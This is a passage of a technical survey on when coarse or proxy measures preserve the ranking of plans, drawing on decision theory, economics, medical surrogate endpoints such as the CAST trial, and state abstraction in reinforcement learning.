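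In their example, the state of the world is a point on a grid, and people have been moving it toward a spot they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained or would have gained without it. Under the original definition, a reversal that lowers the value by 0.1 is as good evidence of hackability as one that lowers it by 7, though the two are far apart on this scale. The scale measures the harm from a given policy, but it doesn't show which proxies would lead an agent to choose that policy.

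## Proofs from decision theory: when the mix inside a lump stays the same

The proof that lumping unequal outcomes causes reversals relies on plans that single out one outcome in a lump, such as a sure 4 or a sure 6. Often no such plan is available. For example, a doctor may be able to raise a patient's chance of recovery but not choose how complete the recovery is. A coarse measure can then rank every available plan correctly, however much the outcomes inside a lump differ.

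To see why, work out a plan's expected value one lump at a time. Multiply the probability that the plan reaches a lump by the average fine value of what it gives there, and add up the results:

value of plan A = Σ P_A(L) × m_A(L)

Here P_A(L) is the probability that plan A reaches lump L, m_A(L) is the average fine value inside L under A, and the sum runs over all the lumps. The equation holds for any plan and any choice of lumps.

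Suppose the average value inside each lump is the same under every plan that can reach it, and each lump's score is that average. Each plan's coarse value then equals its fine value, so the two measures rank all the plans identically, including ties. The requirement that the averages stay the same is called the *stable-mix condition*, although the mix itself can vary. For example, in a lump that contains the values 0, 2 and 4, a plan that always gives 2 and a plan that gives 0 or 4 at even odds have different mixes but the same average.

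The first two plans below have the same even mixes as the running example, so they meet the condition, and the one with the higher success rate ranks higher. If the first plan's successes all have the value 6, the ranking reverses.

| Plan | Success rate | Average success | Average failure | Fine value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, even mixes | 60% | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Second plan, even mixes | 50% | 8 | 2 | 5 |
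| First plan, every success a 6 | 60% | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |

With three or more lumps, the spacing of the scores matters even if the mix inside each lump stays the same. Suppose three lumps have average values of 0, 8 and 10 but are scored 0, 1 and 2. A plan that always reaches the middle lump is worth 8 and scores 1. A plan with a 60% chance of the top lump and a 40% chance of the bottom one is worth only 6 but scores 1.2.

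Randomizing between plans doesn't break the condition, although it did break the simplifications on finite sets of policies. If the successes of two plans both average 8, so do the successes of a plan that picks one of the two by coin toss. Repetition is also harmless when the total value is the sum of the daily values and each lump's score is its average, because if the score's expected value is right every day, its expected total is right too. A new plan that reaches a lump in a different way does break the condition.

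### When the mix differs between plans

The same equation shows how much a change in the mix matters. Going from the second plan in the table to the third row raises the success rate by ten percentage points, which adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 at the second plan's averages. But the average success falls from 8 to 6, which subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, for a net change of −0.6. The plan with the 60% success rate would be better only if its successes averaged more than 7.

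Even when the mix differs, the plan with more successes still ranks higher if it does at least as well on average inside each lump. The ranking can reverse only if that plan does worse on average among its successes or among its failures. This could happen if a school moved teaching time to pupils just below the pass mark. More of them would pass, but the strongest and weakest pupils might both learn less.

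When the mixes are unknown, a large enough gap between two plans' coarse scores still determines which ranks higher on the fine measure. Suppose each lump's score is the midpoint between the values of its best and worst outcomes, and w is the largest difference between those two values in any lump. Each plan's expected value is then within w/2 of its coarse score, so a plan that scores more than w above another must also rank higher on the fine measure.

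This *margin rule* is demanding in the running example. The midpoints are 2 and 8, and the spread in each lump is 4. The coarse gap is 6 times the difference in success rates, so the rule requires a difference of more than two thirds. A 90% success rate against 20% qualifies. Even if the first plan's successes all score 6 and its failures 0, while the second plan's successes score 10 and its failures 4, the first plan averages 5.4 and the second 5.2. At 60% against 50%, the difference is too small for the rule to guarantee the ranking.

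Partial knowledge of the mix makes the rule more useful. Suppose past data show that successes always average between 7.5 and 8.5, and failures between 1.5 and 2.5. Each plan's value is then within 0.5 of its coarse value, and a coarse gap of more than 1 is enough, which means a difference in success rates of about 17 percentage points. The data have to cover the plans under comparison, though. A range estimated from old plans is no guide to a plan that produces successes in some new way. (In a decision with many steps, the errors can also build up from step to step.)

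### A surrogate endpoint that failed

Medical researchers face this problem with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. A drug trial may record blood pressure or tumor size because deaths take years to count. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the true outcome should be distributed the same way whichever treatment they received. This is the stable-mix condition, with each value of the surrogate as a lump.

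The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case in which this condition failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than people who have few. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting them to save lives. To test this, CAST took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed during a trial period and randomly assigned them to one of the drugs or a placebo.

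Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but there were 43 such deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs were clearly worse than placebo for survival, even though they were clearly better on the surrogate.

The link between extra beats and death was real, but it came from patients who were not taking these drugs. It gave the share of survivors in each lump only when the rhythm was left untreated. Patients whom the drugs moved into the "few extra beats" lump died more often. Beta blockers suppress extra beats much less effectively than these drugs, yet trials had shown by the early 1980s that they lower mortality after a heart attack.

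A strong correlation between a surrogate and the true outcome is not enough to trust the surrogate for a new treatment. We also need either some reason to think that the treatment works only through the surrogate, or trials of similar treatments that measured both.

### Hicks's composite commodity

The composite commodity theorem, which John Hicks published in *Value and Capital* (1939), is the counterpart of the stable-mix condition in economics. Under this theorem, economists may treat a group of goods, such as "fruit", as a single good if the prices of all the goods in the group always change in the same proportion.

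Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and define a unit of fruit as one dollar's worth at these prices. Twelve units could be 12 apples, 6 pears, or 4 of each. If both prices double, each combination costs $24. A unit of fruit now costs $2 but gives the shopper the same options, so the best use of twelve units is also the same. We can therefore value twelve units of fruit without knowing the price level, and the shopper will divide a budget between fruit and everything else as if fruit were one good.

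If only pears double in price, 12 apples cost $12 and 6 pears cost $24, so twelve units of fruit no longer have a single price. The shopper will probably buy relatively more apples, and an analyst who records only total units can no longer tell how well off the shopper is.

Unlike the stable-mix condition, Hicks's condition allows the mix to vary with the amount. A richer shopper may buy a larger share of pears, because the theorem lets the value of fruit depend on its quantity in any way. Shoppers can choose freely among the combinations that a given quantity of fruit can buy, but that set of combinations must stay the same.

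### Small worlds and the grand world

Decision theorists met the problem of lumping as soon as they tried to apply their theory to ordinary choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and values from a person's preferences among acts. In the ideal case, a state of the world leaves out nothing relevant, and a person makes only one decision, how to live. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage's admission that this "grand decision" is highly unrealistic. People make actual decisions in what Savage called a *small world*, which ignores some distinctions between states of the *grand world*.

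An outcome in a small world, such as "win $100", is a lump of finer outcomes, because the value of the money depends on everything the small world leaves out. Savage saw that a person's preferences in a small world could satisfy all of his theory's postulates and still imply the wrong probabilities.

For example, suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, and a dollar is worth 2 in a slump and 1 in a boom. One bet pays $100 in a slump and another pays $150 in a boom. Their expected values are 100 and 75, so the slump bet is better. Someone who values a dollar at 1 in both cases would score them at 50 and 75 and choose the boom bet. The mix of slump dollars and boom dollars inside "win a dollar" differs between the bets, because one pays only in slumps and the other only in booms.

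An observer could make the opposite mistake by assuming that a dollar always has the same value. After watching a person choose among such bets, the observer would conclude that the person thinks a slump has a probability of two thirds. That figure fits all the choices, because doubling the weight on slumps has the same effect as doubling the value of a dollar in a slump, but it is not the probability the person actually assigns to a slump. Savage called a small world with this defect a "pseudo-microcosm".

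Savage could not test for this defect from within the small world. Comparing a small world's probabilities with the correct ones requires the grand world, and Savage found this solution unsatisfactory because it meant "taking the grand world much too seriously". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, while modern Bayesians act as though it is always the rational way to choose.

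Bordley and Hazen (1992) show in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* that Savage's axioms don't guarantee that maximizing expected utility in a small world is optimal unless the gambles in different small worlds are statistically independent. Independence keeps the mix inside each lump the same. If a lottery is independent of the economy, then "win $100" contains slumps and booms in their usual proportions, whichever ticket somebody buys.

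Bordley and Hazen show that without independence, the axioms can lead to choices that look like violations of expected utility in the small world. Their results include models in which people seem to care about disappointment or the spread of a gamble's results. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable responses to connections that the observer has left out, though this doesn't show that most of them are.

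Modica instead drops the grand world and lets people doubt their models. In standard theory, an act that gives the same outcome in every listed state is as good as that outcome. Modica does not assume this, because an unlisted circumstance might interfere. An act that seems to guarantee a very good outcome is then worth a little less than that outcome, and an act that seems to guarantee a very bad one is worth a little more. Values shrink toward that of some middle outcome by a factor between 0 and 1, which is closer to 1 when the person trusts the model more.

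If the middle outcome is worth 5 and the factor is 0.9, an act that seems to guarantee a 10 is worth 9.5, and one that seems to guarantee a 0 is worth 0.5. When the factor is the same for every outcome, it rescales the values linearly, so doubt about the model doesn't change the ranking of acts. But if people trust their model less where outcomes are extreme, the factor differs between outcomes. This changes the relative spacing of the values and can change the ranking of gambles.

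### Averaging propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) seems to remove the problem of small worlds altogether. In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each proposition has a probability and a value. The value of "A or B", when A and B can't both be true, is an average of their values weighted by their probabilities:

value(A or B) = [P(A) × value(A) + P(B) × value(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

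London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use the version of this theory that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. One of its axioms, *averaging*, requires that if A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks between them. They also point out that the theory is *partition invariant*, meaning that a plan's calculated value is the same however we divide the outcomes into lumps.

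A coarse measure can misrank plans even though Jeffrey's theory is partition invariant. When Jeffrey's theory values a plan by success and failure, it uses the value of "success and I choose this plan", which can differ from plan to plan. A coarse measure uses one value of "success" for every plan, and the stable-mix condition describes when it may do so.

Suppose somebody is equally likely to choose either of two plans. The first has a 60% success rate, and every success is a 6. The second has a 50% success rate, and its successes are an even mix averaging 8. Failures average 2 under both plans. Across the two plans, a success is worth about 6.9 on average. Using that figure for both plans gives the first a value of about 4.9 and the second about 4.5, although their true values are 4.4 and 5. The average over both plans is correct, at 4.7, but the ranking is wrong. The same thing happens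 when analysts estimate the value of a success from pooled data.

London and Mohseni describe a case where people can choose inside a lump once they notice that they can. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either cooperate by dividing it or fight over it. At first both options look equally good. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The option "cooperate" therefore lumps together one division that suits both of them and one that suits neither.

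If the good division is worth 3 to each of them and the bad one is worth −3, then "cooperate" averages 0, the same as fighting. The average is the right score only if they can't control the division. Since they can, they should compare fighting with the good division, which is worth 3. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has a strictly positive expected benefit. The benefit comes from new choices inside the lump, which also make the old coarse ranking unreliable.

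*Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory to people whose concepts change, and so covers what should happen to the rest of a person's valuations when they split a lump. Its six axioms lead to three rules. The values of outcomes that the change leaves alone can shift only by a linear transformation, the probabilities of unaffected events stay in proportion to one another, and enough probabilities never change.

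Splitting one lump into finer outcomes therefore doesn't reorder the plans that never reach it, because their values all undergo the same linear relabeling. Plans that reach the lump can change rank, because the rules don't fix the values of the new outcomes.

Dietrich also distinguishes coarse concepts from incomplete ones. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant may think of a tsunami without considering which direction it comes from. This lumps the directions together, and an average over them could be good enough. A planner who never thinks of tsunamis has left some states out of every lump, and no choice of scores for the existing lumps makes up for that.

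Lumping states can even make a plan impossible to describe. Take a bet that makes someone rich if a coin lands heads and poor otherwise. A description that merges heads and tails but keeps "rich" and "poor" separate can't assign this bet a single outcome. The states need to be fine enough to determine which lump of outcomes each plan leads to.

### Lumping and aversion to risk

The stable-mix condition also assumes that expected value is the correct way to rank plans. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a different rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, under which people may give extra weight to how badly things could go, beyond any caution already reflected in the values of the outcomes.

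The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each step up to the next better outcome, it adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that aren't certain.

*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows that lumping changes the result of this calculation even when the mix is known. Take a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Now lump 0 and 1. Given that one of them happens, they are equally likely, so the lump has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble becomes a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

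A sure 1/2 lies between these two results, so it is worse than the gamble in the detailed description and better than the gamble in the lumped one. Lumping therefore reverses the ranking even though the mix doesn't change. Expected utility gives the same answer under both descriptions, provided that each lump's score is its average.

Thoma and Weisberg use this to question the main argument for the rule, that it fits the common choices in the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The risk-weighted rule allows both preferences. For example, if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have values of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², the rule values the sure million at 1 and the first gamble at 0.9901. It values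 the 10% chance of $5 million at 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million at 0.0121.

But a million dollars is itself a lump, since life can still go well or badly afterward. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centered on the prize's value and with a standard deviation of 0.2. The million then has a risk-weighted value of 0.887, and the gamble 0.900. The cautious rule now ranks the gamble higher because the million is no longer a sure thing.

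They tried to restore the usual choices by making r more cautious, in the form r(p) = p^x. No value of x worked with a standard deviation of 0.2. Values from 2.05 to almost 2.9 worked with a standard deviation of 0.1, but a standard deviation that small requires near certainty that bad luck won't cancel out the benefit of the million. They consider even x = 2 extreme, since a person with that rule would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $299.

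One reply is that people may decide for themselves how much detail matters. If somebody regards the million as a final outcome, the simple description is the right one. Thoma and Weisberg give two reasons for the usual view that the most detailed description should take priority: value lies in the detailed outcomes, and any detail that could change a decision seems relevant to it.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that people who follow the risk-weighted rule lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak answers that this doesn't make them irrational, but grants that it is one of the theory's drawbacks. Both positions are compatible with the calculation above. Unlike a person who ranks plans by expected value, a person who accepts the risk-weighted rule can't rely on stable mixes alone when using a coarse measure.

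### Judging a description by its worst case

Sometimes the outcomes inside a lump have no probabilities. The parties to a contract, for example, choose between written clauses that many different events would satisfy. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) studies choices between such descriptions. Someone may prefer "a banana" to "an apple" and still prefer a crisp apple to an overripe, dented banana.

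They show that two axioms are enough to make a person rank descriptions by their worst cases:

- A more specific description is always at least as good as a less specific one that covers it.
- If two descriptions are each better than a third, then "one or the other of the two" is also better than the third.

If a person's preferences satisfy both conditions, some ranking of detailed outcomes underlies them. One description is at least as good as another exactly when every outcome that fits the first is at least as good as some outcome that fits the second. With finitely many outcomes, this means that the worst outcome that fits the first is at least as good as the worst that fits the second. An observer can recover a ranking of the detailed outcomes from choices between descriptions alone.

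The worst-case rule conflicts with Jeffrey's averaging. In the running example, it ranks "success" no higher than "a success worth 6", because 6 is the worst success. Averaging ranks "success" higher whenever a 10 is possible. A cautious person would therefore choose a sure 7 over "success", while someone who expects an even mix of 6s and 10s would choose "success", which is worth 8 on average.

Piermont and Pivato motivate the worst-case rule with hostile settings. A negotiator assumes that the other side will use any loophole, and a legislator knows that opponents will describe a bill by its most harmful possible effects. If an opponent picks the outcome and always picks the worst one, the mix inside each lump stays the same, so scoring lumps by their worst outcomes ranks all plans correctly. If the chooser or an ally picks the outcome instead, the same reasoning supports scoring lumps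 by their best outcomes. Piermont and Pivato note that reversed versions of their axioms lead to this rule.

The two lumps score 0 and 6 in the worst case, 2 and 8 on average, and 4 and 10 in the best case. The gap is 6 each time, so all three scores give the same ranking of plans by success rate. They would disagree if one lump were wider than the other or if there were more than two lumps. None of them is reliable if an opponent picks the outcome under one plan and chance determines it under another.

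### Keeping the ranking and keeping information

A coarse measure can preserve a ranking while losing a great deal of information. Izumo (2025), in *Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, measures this loss for grades and other coarse evaluations. Izumo spreads each lump's share of cases evenly over all the scores in that lump, then measures how far the result is from the original distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Izumo proves that the loss is zero exactly when the cases were already spread evenly over the scores within each lump.

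In Izumo's example, ten students score 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 on a ten-point test. A pass mark of 5 gives a loss of 0.521, compared with 0.564 for no division. The smallest loss, 0.381, comes from a pass mark of 7, which only one student reaches. Izumo notes that a teacher might find this counterintuitive, though it could suit a school selecting students for an honors class.

This measure of loss concerns only the overall distribution, so it can be zero even when every individual score is lost. If the passing scores are evenly spread from 5 to 10, the flattened distribution is exactly right, but a record of who passed doesn't distinguish a student who scored 5 from one who scored 10.

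Losing no information also differs from the stable-mix condition. If every plan spreads its outcomes evenly within each lump, the averages are stable and the ranking is safe. But the ranking is just as safe if every plan's successes are 90% tens and 10% sixes, even though information is then lost. Nor is the size of the loss enough to identify a reversal. Take a plan with a 60% success rate and evenly mixed failures. The loss is about 0.42 whether its successes are all sixes or all tens, but the plan is worth 4.4 with sixes and 6.8 with tens. If the alternative has a 50% success rate and even mixes, only the plan with sixes produces a reversal.

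A related question is which information a coarse report should keep when somebody will use it to decide what to do. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one report is at least as useful as another for every possible set of values only if we could produce the second from the first by merging its categories or adding noise. For reports without noise, the first must therefore contain every distinction in the second, because for each distinction left out, there is some decision that depends on it.

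The best categories can therefore change completely with the decision, or even with the number of categories allowed. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of twelve compartments, arranged in three rows and four columns. A searcher may check either one row, earning 4 if the parcel is there, or one column, earning 5 if it is there. A helper who knows the location can send the searcher one of a fixed number of messages.

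With three messages, the helper should name the row, and the searcher always earns 4. Naming columns instead would cover only three of the four and earn 3.75 on average. With four messages, the helper should name the column, and the searcher always earns 5. The two reports share no information, because knowing the row doesn't help to guess the column. Someone with only the three-category report couldn't turn it into the four-category one by splitting a category, and would need the original data.

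## State abstraction in reinforcement learning: theorems and simulations

A robot walking down a wide hallway toward an exit needs its distance from the exit but not its distance from the left wall. Its programmer can therefore treat all positions at the same distance from the exit as one state. Reinforcement learning researchers use this kind of grouping, called state abstraction, because decision problems quickly become too large to solve. Abel and colleagues point out that when a robot moves objects around, the number of states it must consider grows exponentially with the number of objects.

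Lumping states rules out every policy that acts differently in two states of the same lump. It also replaces the value of each remaining policy with an estimate from a smaller problem, and these estimates may rank the policies differently from the true values.

### How lumps become a smaller problem

To build the smaller problem, we give each state s in a lump a weight w(s), so that the weights in each lump add up to 1. The reward for an action in a lump is then the weighted average of its rewards in the lump's states, and the probability of moving to another lump is a weighted average too:

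R(L, a) = Σ w(s) × R(s, a)

P(M | L, a) = Σ w(s) × P(next state is in M | s, a)

Both sums run over the states s in lump L. Suppose L has two states, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If an action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, its reward in L is 0.25. If it leads to lump M with probability 0.8 from the first state and 0.4 from the second, it leads there with probability 0.5 from L. After solving the smaller problem, the agent acts in the original one by taking, in each state, the action chosen for that state's lump.

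The weights are an assumption about the mix of states inside each lump. Abel and colleagues allow any weights. An agent that learns from experience in effect weights the states by how often it visits them, which depends on its policy. The stable-mix condition can therefore fail just because the agent changes its policy.

### Five kinds of abstraction

How much of the ranking a state abstraction preserves depends on what the states it groups together have in common. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier methods into five kinds. Most of them rely on *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. The optimal Q-value is the Q-value when that policy is optimal.

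| States in a lump share | What survives |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of moving to each lump, for every action | The value of every policy that treats lumped states alike |
| Q-values of every action under every policy | The value of every policy that treats lumped states alike |
| Optimal Q-values of every action | The optimal Q-values, and so the best policy |
| The optimal action and its value | The optimal action and its value |
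| The optimal action | Only the optimal action, which planning in the smaller problem may miss |

Each condition in the table implies the ones below it, so the lumps can get larger further down.

The strictest condition is also known as *bisimulation*. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives a short proof that it preserves values. For a policy that acts the same way throughout each lump, let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between its Q-values in the smaller problem and its true Q-values. The next reward and the probability of each next lump are the same in both problems, so any gap must come from later steps. The gap at those steps is at most δ, and discounting multiplies it by γ. So δ is at most γδ, and since γ is less than 1, δ must be zero.

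Bisimulation therefore preserves the whole ranking of these policies, including ties. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for reward functions, because no strict preference turns into a tie.

The second condition allows states to share a lump even if they lead to different places, as long as the differences cancel out. In an example of Hutter's, the agent's actions have no effect, so all policies have the same value. With γ = 0.5, one state earns 1/6 and then moves to the other lump half the time. Another state in the same lump earns nothing but always moves to the other lump. The other lump is worth 4/3 and this one is worth 2/3. The first state is therefore worth 1/6 + 0.5 × (½ × 2/3 + ½ × 4/3) = 2/3, and the second is worth 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3. Hutter shows that the smaller problem gives the right values here, even though states in the same lump have different probabilities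 of moving to the other lump.

### Keeping the best policy but not the ranking

The third condition concerns only optimal behavior rather than every policy. An abstraction that meets it is enough to find the best policy, but it can reverse the ranking of others.

Suppose a trader has two kinds of customer. A cash customer pays 1 on the spot, and a credit customer pays 1 only after receiving an invoice. If the trader acts optimally afterward, selling to either customer is worth 1 and refusing to sell is worth 0. The two states meet the third condition, so we can lump them as "with a customer". With equal weights and no discounting, a sale in the smaller problem brings in 0.5 on the spot and leads half the time to an invoice that will bring in 1, which gives the correct total of 1.

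Now let the trader choose between visiting a credit customer and doing a side job that pays 0.3.

| Policy | True value | Value in the smaller problem |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, sell and send the invoice | 1 | 1 |
| Do the side job | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Visit and sell, but never send invoices | 0 | 0.5 |

The best policy is the same in both columns, but the other two swap ranks. In the smaller problem, the careless trader's value includes cash payments that this customer will never make. This doesn't affect an algorithm that goes straight to the best policy, but one that improves its policy step by step could switch from the side job to selling without invoices and record the change as progress.

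Most research on state abstraction is about finding the best policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) makes this point about a long list of earlier work, including the five conditions. It proposes separate conditions for *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how good one policy is from data collected under another. Comparing several given policies, none of them optimal, requires either conditions designed for evaluation or one of the two strictest kinds of abstraction.

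### When only the best action is the same

The fifth condition preserves the best action in every state, but an agent solving the smaller problem may not find that action. Suppose the best thing to do with any box is to open it, whether it contains 10 or nothing. Lumping full and empty boxes together with equal weights makes every box worth 5, so an agent that can either walk to a box known to be empty or take a sure 3 will choose the empty box. The fourth condition prevents this mistake by also requiring the best action to have the same value in all states that are lumped together.

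Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that with any of the first four kinds of abstraction, planning in the smaller problem gives a policy that is optimal in the original one, but with the fifth the policy can be suboptimal.

The second method, Q-learning, updates an estimated Q-value after every step, using the reward and the best estimate for the next state. With the first three kinds of abstraction, it converges to an optimal policy. With the fourth, the estimates may never settle unless the agent collects its experience with a fixed policy, but the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. With the fifth, Q-learning can settle on estimates that are highest for the wrong actions. Walsh and colleagues say that methods that search directly among policies may still work with the fifth kind.

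They illustrate the differences with a grid in which the agent also carries a color and a counter, each with d possible values. It can raise the counter for a penalty of 1, or raise the color for a penalty of 1 plus the current color number. Neither action helps it reach the goal. The third kind of abstraction can ignore the counter but has to keep the color, because the color affects the penalty for raising it, even though the agent should never take that action. The fourth kind can ignore both. If d is 100, each position in the grid has 10,000 combinations of color and counter, which the third kind reduces to 100 and the fourth to 1.

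The fifth kind keeps only the horizontal position, because this alone determines the best action. But planning with only that position gives a suboptimal policy, so the fourth kind gives the smallest problem in which planning is sure to find the best policy.

### Hutter's counterexample

In the box example, the weights were wrong for the choice being made. Hutter gives a case where the weights are correct for each action but the ranking still reverses. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β. The discount factor is 0, so only the next reward counts.

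| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 with equal probability |

Action α yields more reward in both states, so the best policy always takes it. Because the two states share an optimal action, they meet the fifth condition.

We can lump the two states together and score each action by the average reward an agent receives if it always chooses that action. An agent that always chooses α stays in state 0, so α scores 1/6. An agent that always chooses β spends half its time in each state, so β scores ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 1/4. This scoring puts β above α, although α is better in every state.

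The reversal happens because choosing β leads to the high-reward state more often than choosing α does, and this counts in β's favor in the lumped score. If we weight the states the same way for both actions, α always scores higher. With equal weights, for example, α scores (1/6 + 1)/2 = 7/12, while β still scores 1/4.

The scores of 1/6 and 1/4 are accurate long-run averages, so β would be better for an agent that had to pick one action forever and cared only about its average reward. The mistake is to use these averages for an agent that cares only about the next reward. Hutter notes that the example works for every γ below 2/5. Under the policy that always takes α, being in state 1 is worth 5/6 more than being in state 0, and β gives an even chance of getting there. In state 0, that chance is worth γ × 5/12. When γ is above 2/5, this exceeds the immediate reward of 1/6 from α, so the best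 policy takes different actions in the two states, and lumping them together no longer meets even the fifth condition. But Hutter states that other examples produce the same reversal for every discount factor from 0 up to 1.

The example violates the fourth condition, because under the best policy state 0 has value 1/6 and state 1 has value 1. Hutter proves that if the states in each lump share both their optimal action and its value, the smaller problem leads to the best policy for any weights, even ones that differ between actions.

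### States that are only nearly alike

In practice, two states rarely have exactly the same Q-values, so Abel and colleagues allow grouping states that are only similar. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal Q-values of any action differ by at most ε within each group. The loss from using the smaller problem's best policy is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² from any starting state, where γ is the discount factor.

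With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Lumping changes each optimal Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1.
2. As in the running example, choosing once by these estimates loses at most twice the error, or 0.2.
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. The discounted losses add up to at most 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2.

So the policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the same formula gives a bound of 200, which is useless because no policy can be worth more than 100. The bound is useful only if ε is less than (1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.99, the Q-values in each lump must differ by less than 0.005, although Q-values can range from 0 to 100.

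Abel and colleagues also prove bounds for three other kinds of similarity. One lumps states with similar rewards and similar probabilities of moving to each lump, which is an approximate version of bisimulation. This is convenient because nobody has to solve the problem first, but the bound is much weaker:

loss ≤ 2ε × [1 + γ(N − 1)] / (1 − γ)³

Here N is the number of original states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of about 1,800. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, the rewards and probabilities would have to match to within about 0.00001. Exact bisimulation is the strictest of the five conditions and preserves the most, but when the match is only approximate, small errors in probabilities can build up over many steps.

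The other two kinds compare Q-values across actions, so they can group states where the actions compare similarly even if the overall level of the Q-values differs somewhat. Their bounds grow with the number of actions. With four actions, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bounds are at least 80, again on a scale that ends at 10.

Hutter proves the same bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² for a more general setting, where the lumps consist of whole histories of what the agent has seen and done, and the world need not be a Markov decision process. The number of lumps needed therefore doesn't depend on the size of the original problem. With two actions and γ = 0.9, each history has two optimal Q-values between 0 and 10. Cutting both ranges into intervals of 0.01 gives 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, so a million lumps are enough to keep the loss below 2, even if there are infinitely many histories. However, sorting the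 histories into these lumps requires knowing their optimal Q-values.

If the members of each lump share an optimal action, and its value differs by at most ε within the lump, Hutter bounds the error in the estimated optimal values by 3ε/(1 − γ)². Hutter left open whether the loss from following the resulting policy is also bounded.

Hutter's separate result for policies that aren't optimal does preserve rankings. If a policy treats lumped states alike, and its own Q-values differ by at most ε within each lump, its value in the smaller problem is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.1, so if the values of two such policies differ by more than 0.2 in the smaller problem, their true ranking is the same. The trader's policy of never sending invoices fails the condition on Q-values, because under that policy a sale is worth 1 with a cash customer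 and 0 with a credit customer.

If the best policy of the smaller problem also met this condition, the bound on its loss would fall from 2 to 0.2. So most of the allowed loss comes from not knowing how that policy's Q-values vary within the lumps.

### Simulations with similar states

Abel and colleagues tested their first kind of similarity on five small problems with γ = 0.95. They solved each problem completely, then went through the states in random order, grouping those whose optimal Q-values were within ε of each other and weighting the states in each group equally. For each ε, they recorded the number of groups and the true value of the resulting policy from the initial state. They ran 200 trials for Taxi and Random and 20 for the others.

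| Problem | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upworld | Walk to the top of a grid with 10 rows and 4 columns | 40 states shrink to 10 at ε = 0, with no loss |
| NChain | Advance along a chain of 10 states for a reward of 1, or return to the start for 0.2 | Fewer states as ε rises, with no loss |
| Minefield | Walk to the top of a grid while avoiding 5 mines | Fewer states as ε rises, with almost no loss |
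| Taxi | Pick up passengers and take them to their destinations | Fewer states and no loss for ε between 0.02 and 0.025, then a sharp fall in value |
| Random | Choose among 3 actions in 100 states, each action leading to one of two random states | No reduction at ε = 0, then a gradual fall in both the number of states and the value |

These losses are often far below the bound. At ε = 0.02, the bound allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20, but the policy for Taxi lost nothing. Abel and colleagues attribute the sharp fall at larger ε to the task, in which the taxi earns a reward only if it delivers its passengers. Once a lump combines states that the taxi must distinguish to do that, it earns nothing. In the Random problem, many policies are nearly optimal, and some of them remain available as the lumps grow.

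The experimenters solved each problem before lumping its states, so the results show how far a problem can shrink but not how much work this saves. The simulations also measured only the policy that came out best in the smaller problem, so they provide no direct evidence about the ranking of the others. In Upworld, though, all cells in a row have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each row. The rows therefore meet the strictest condition, which guarantees that the smaller problem correctly ranks all policies that ignore columns, however many columns the grid has.

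### Matching actions and mixing states

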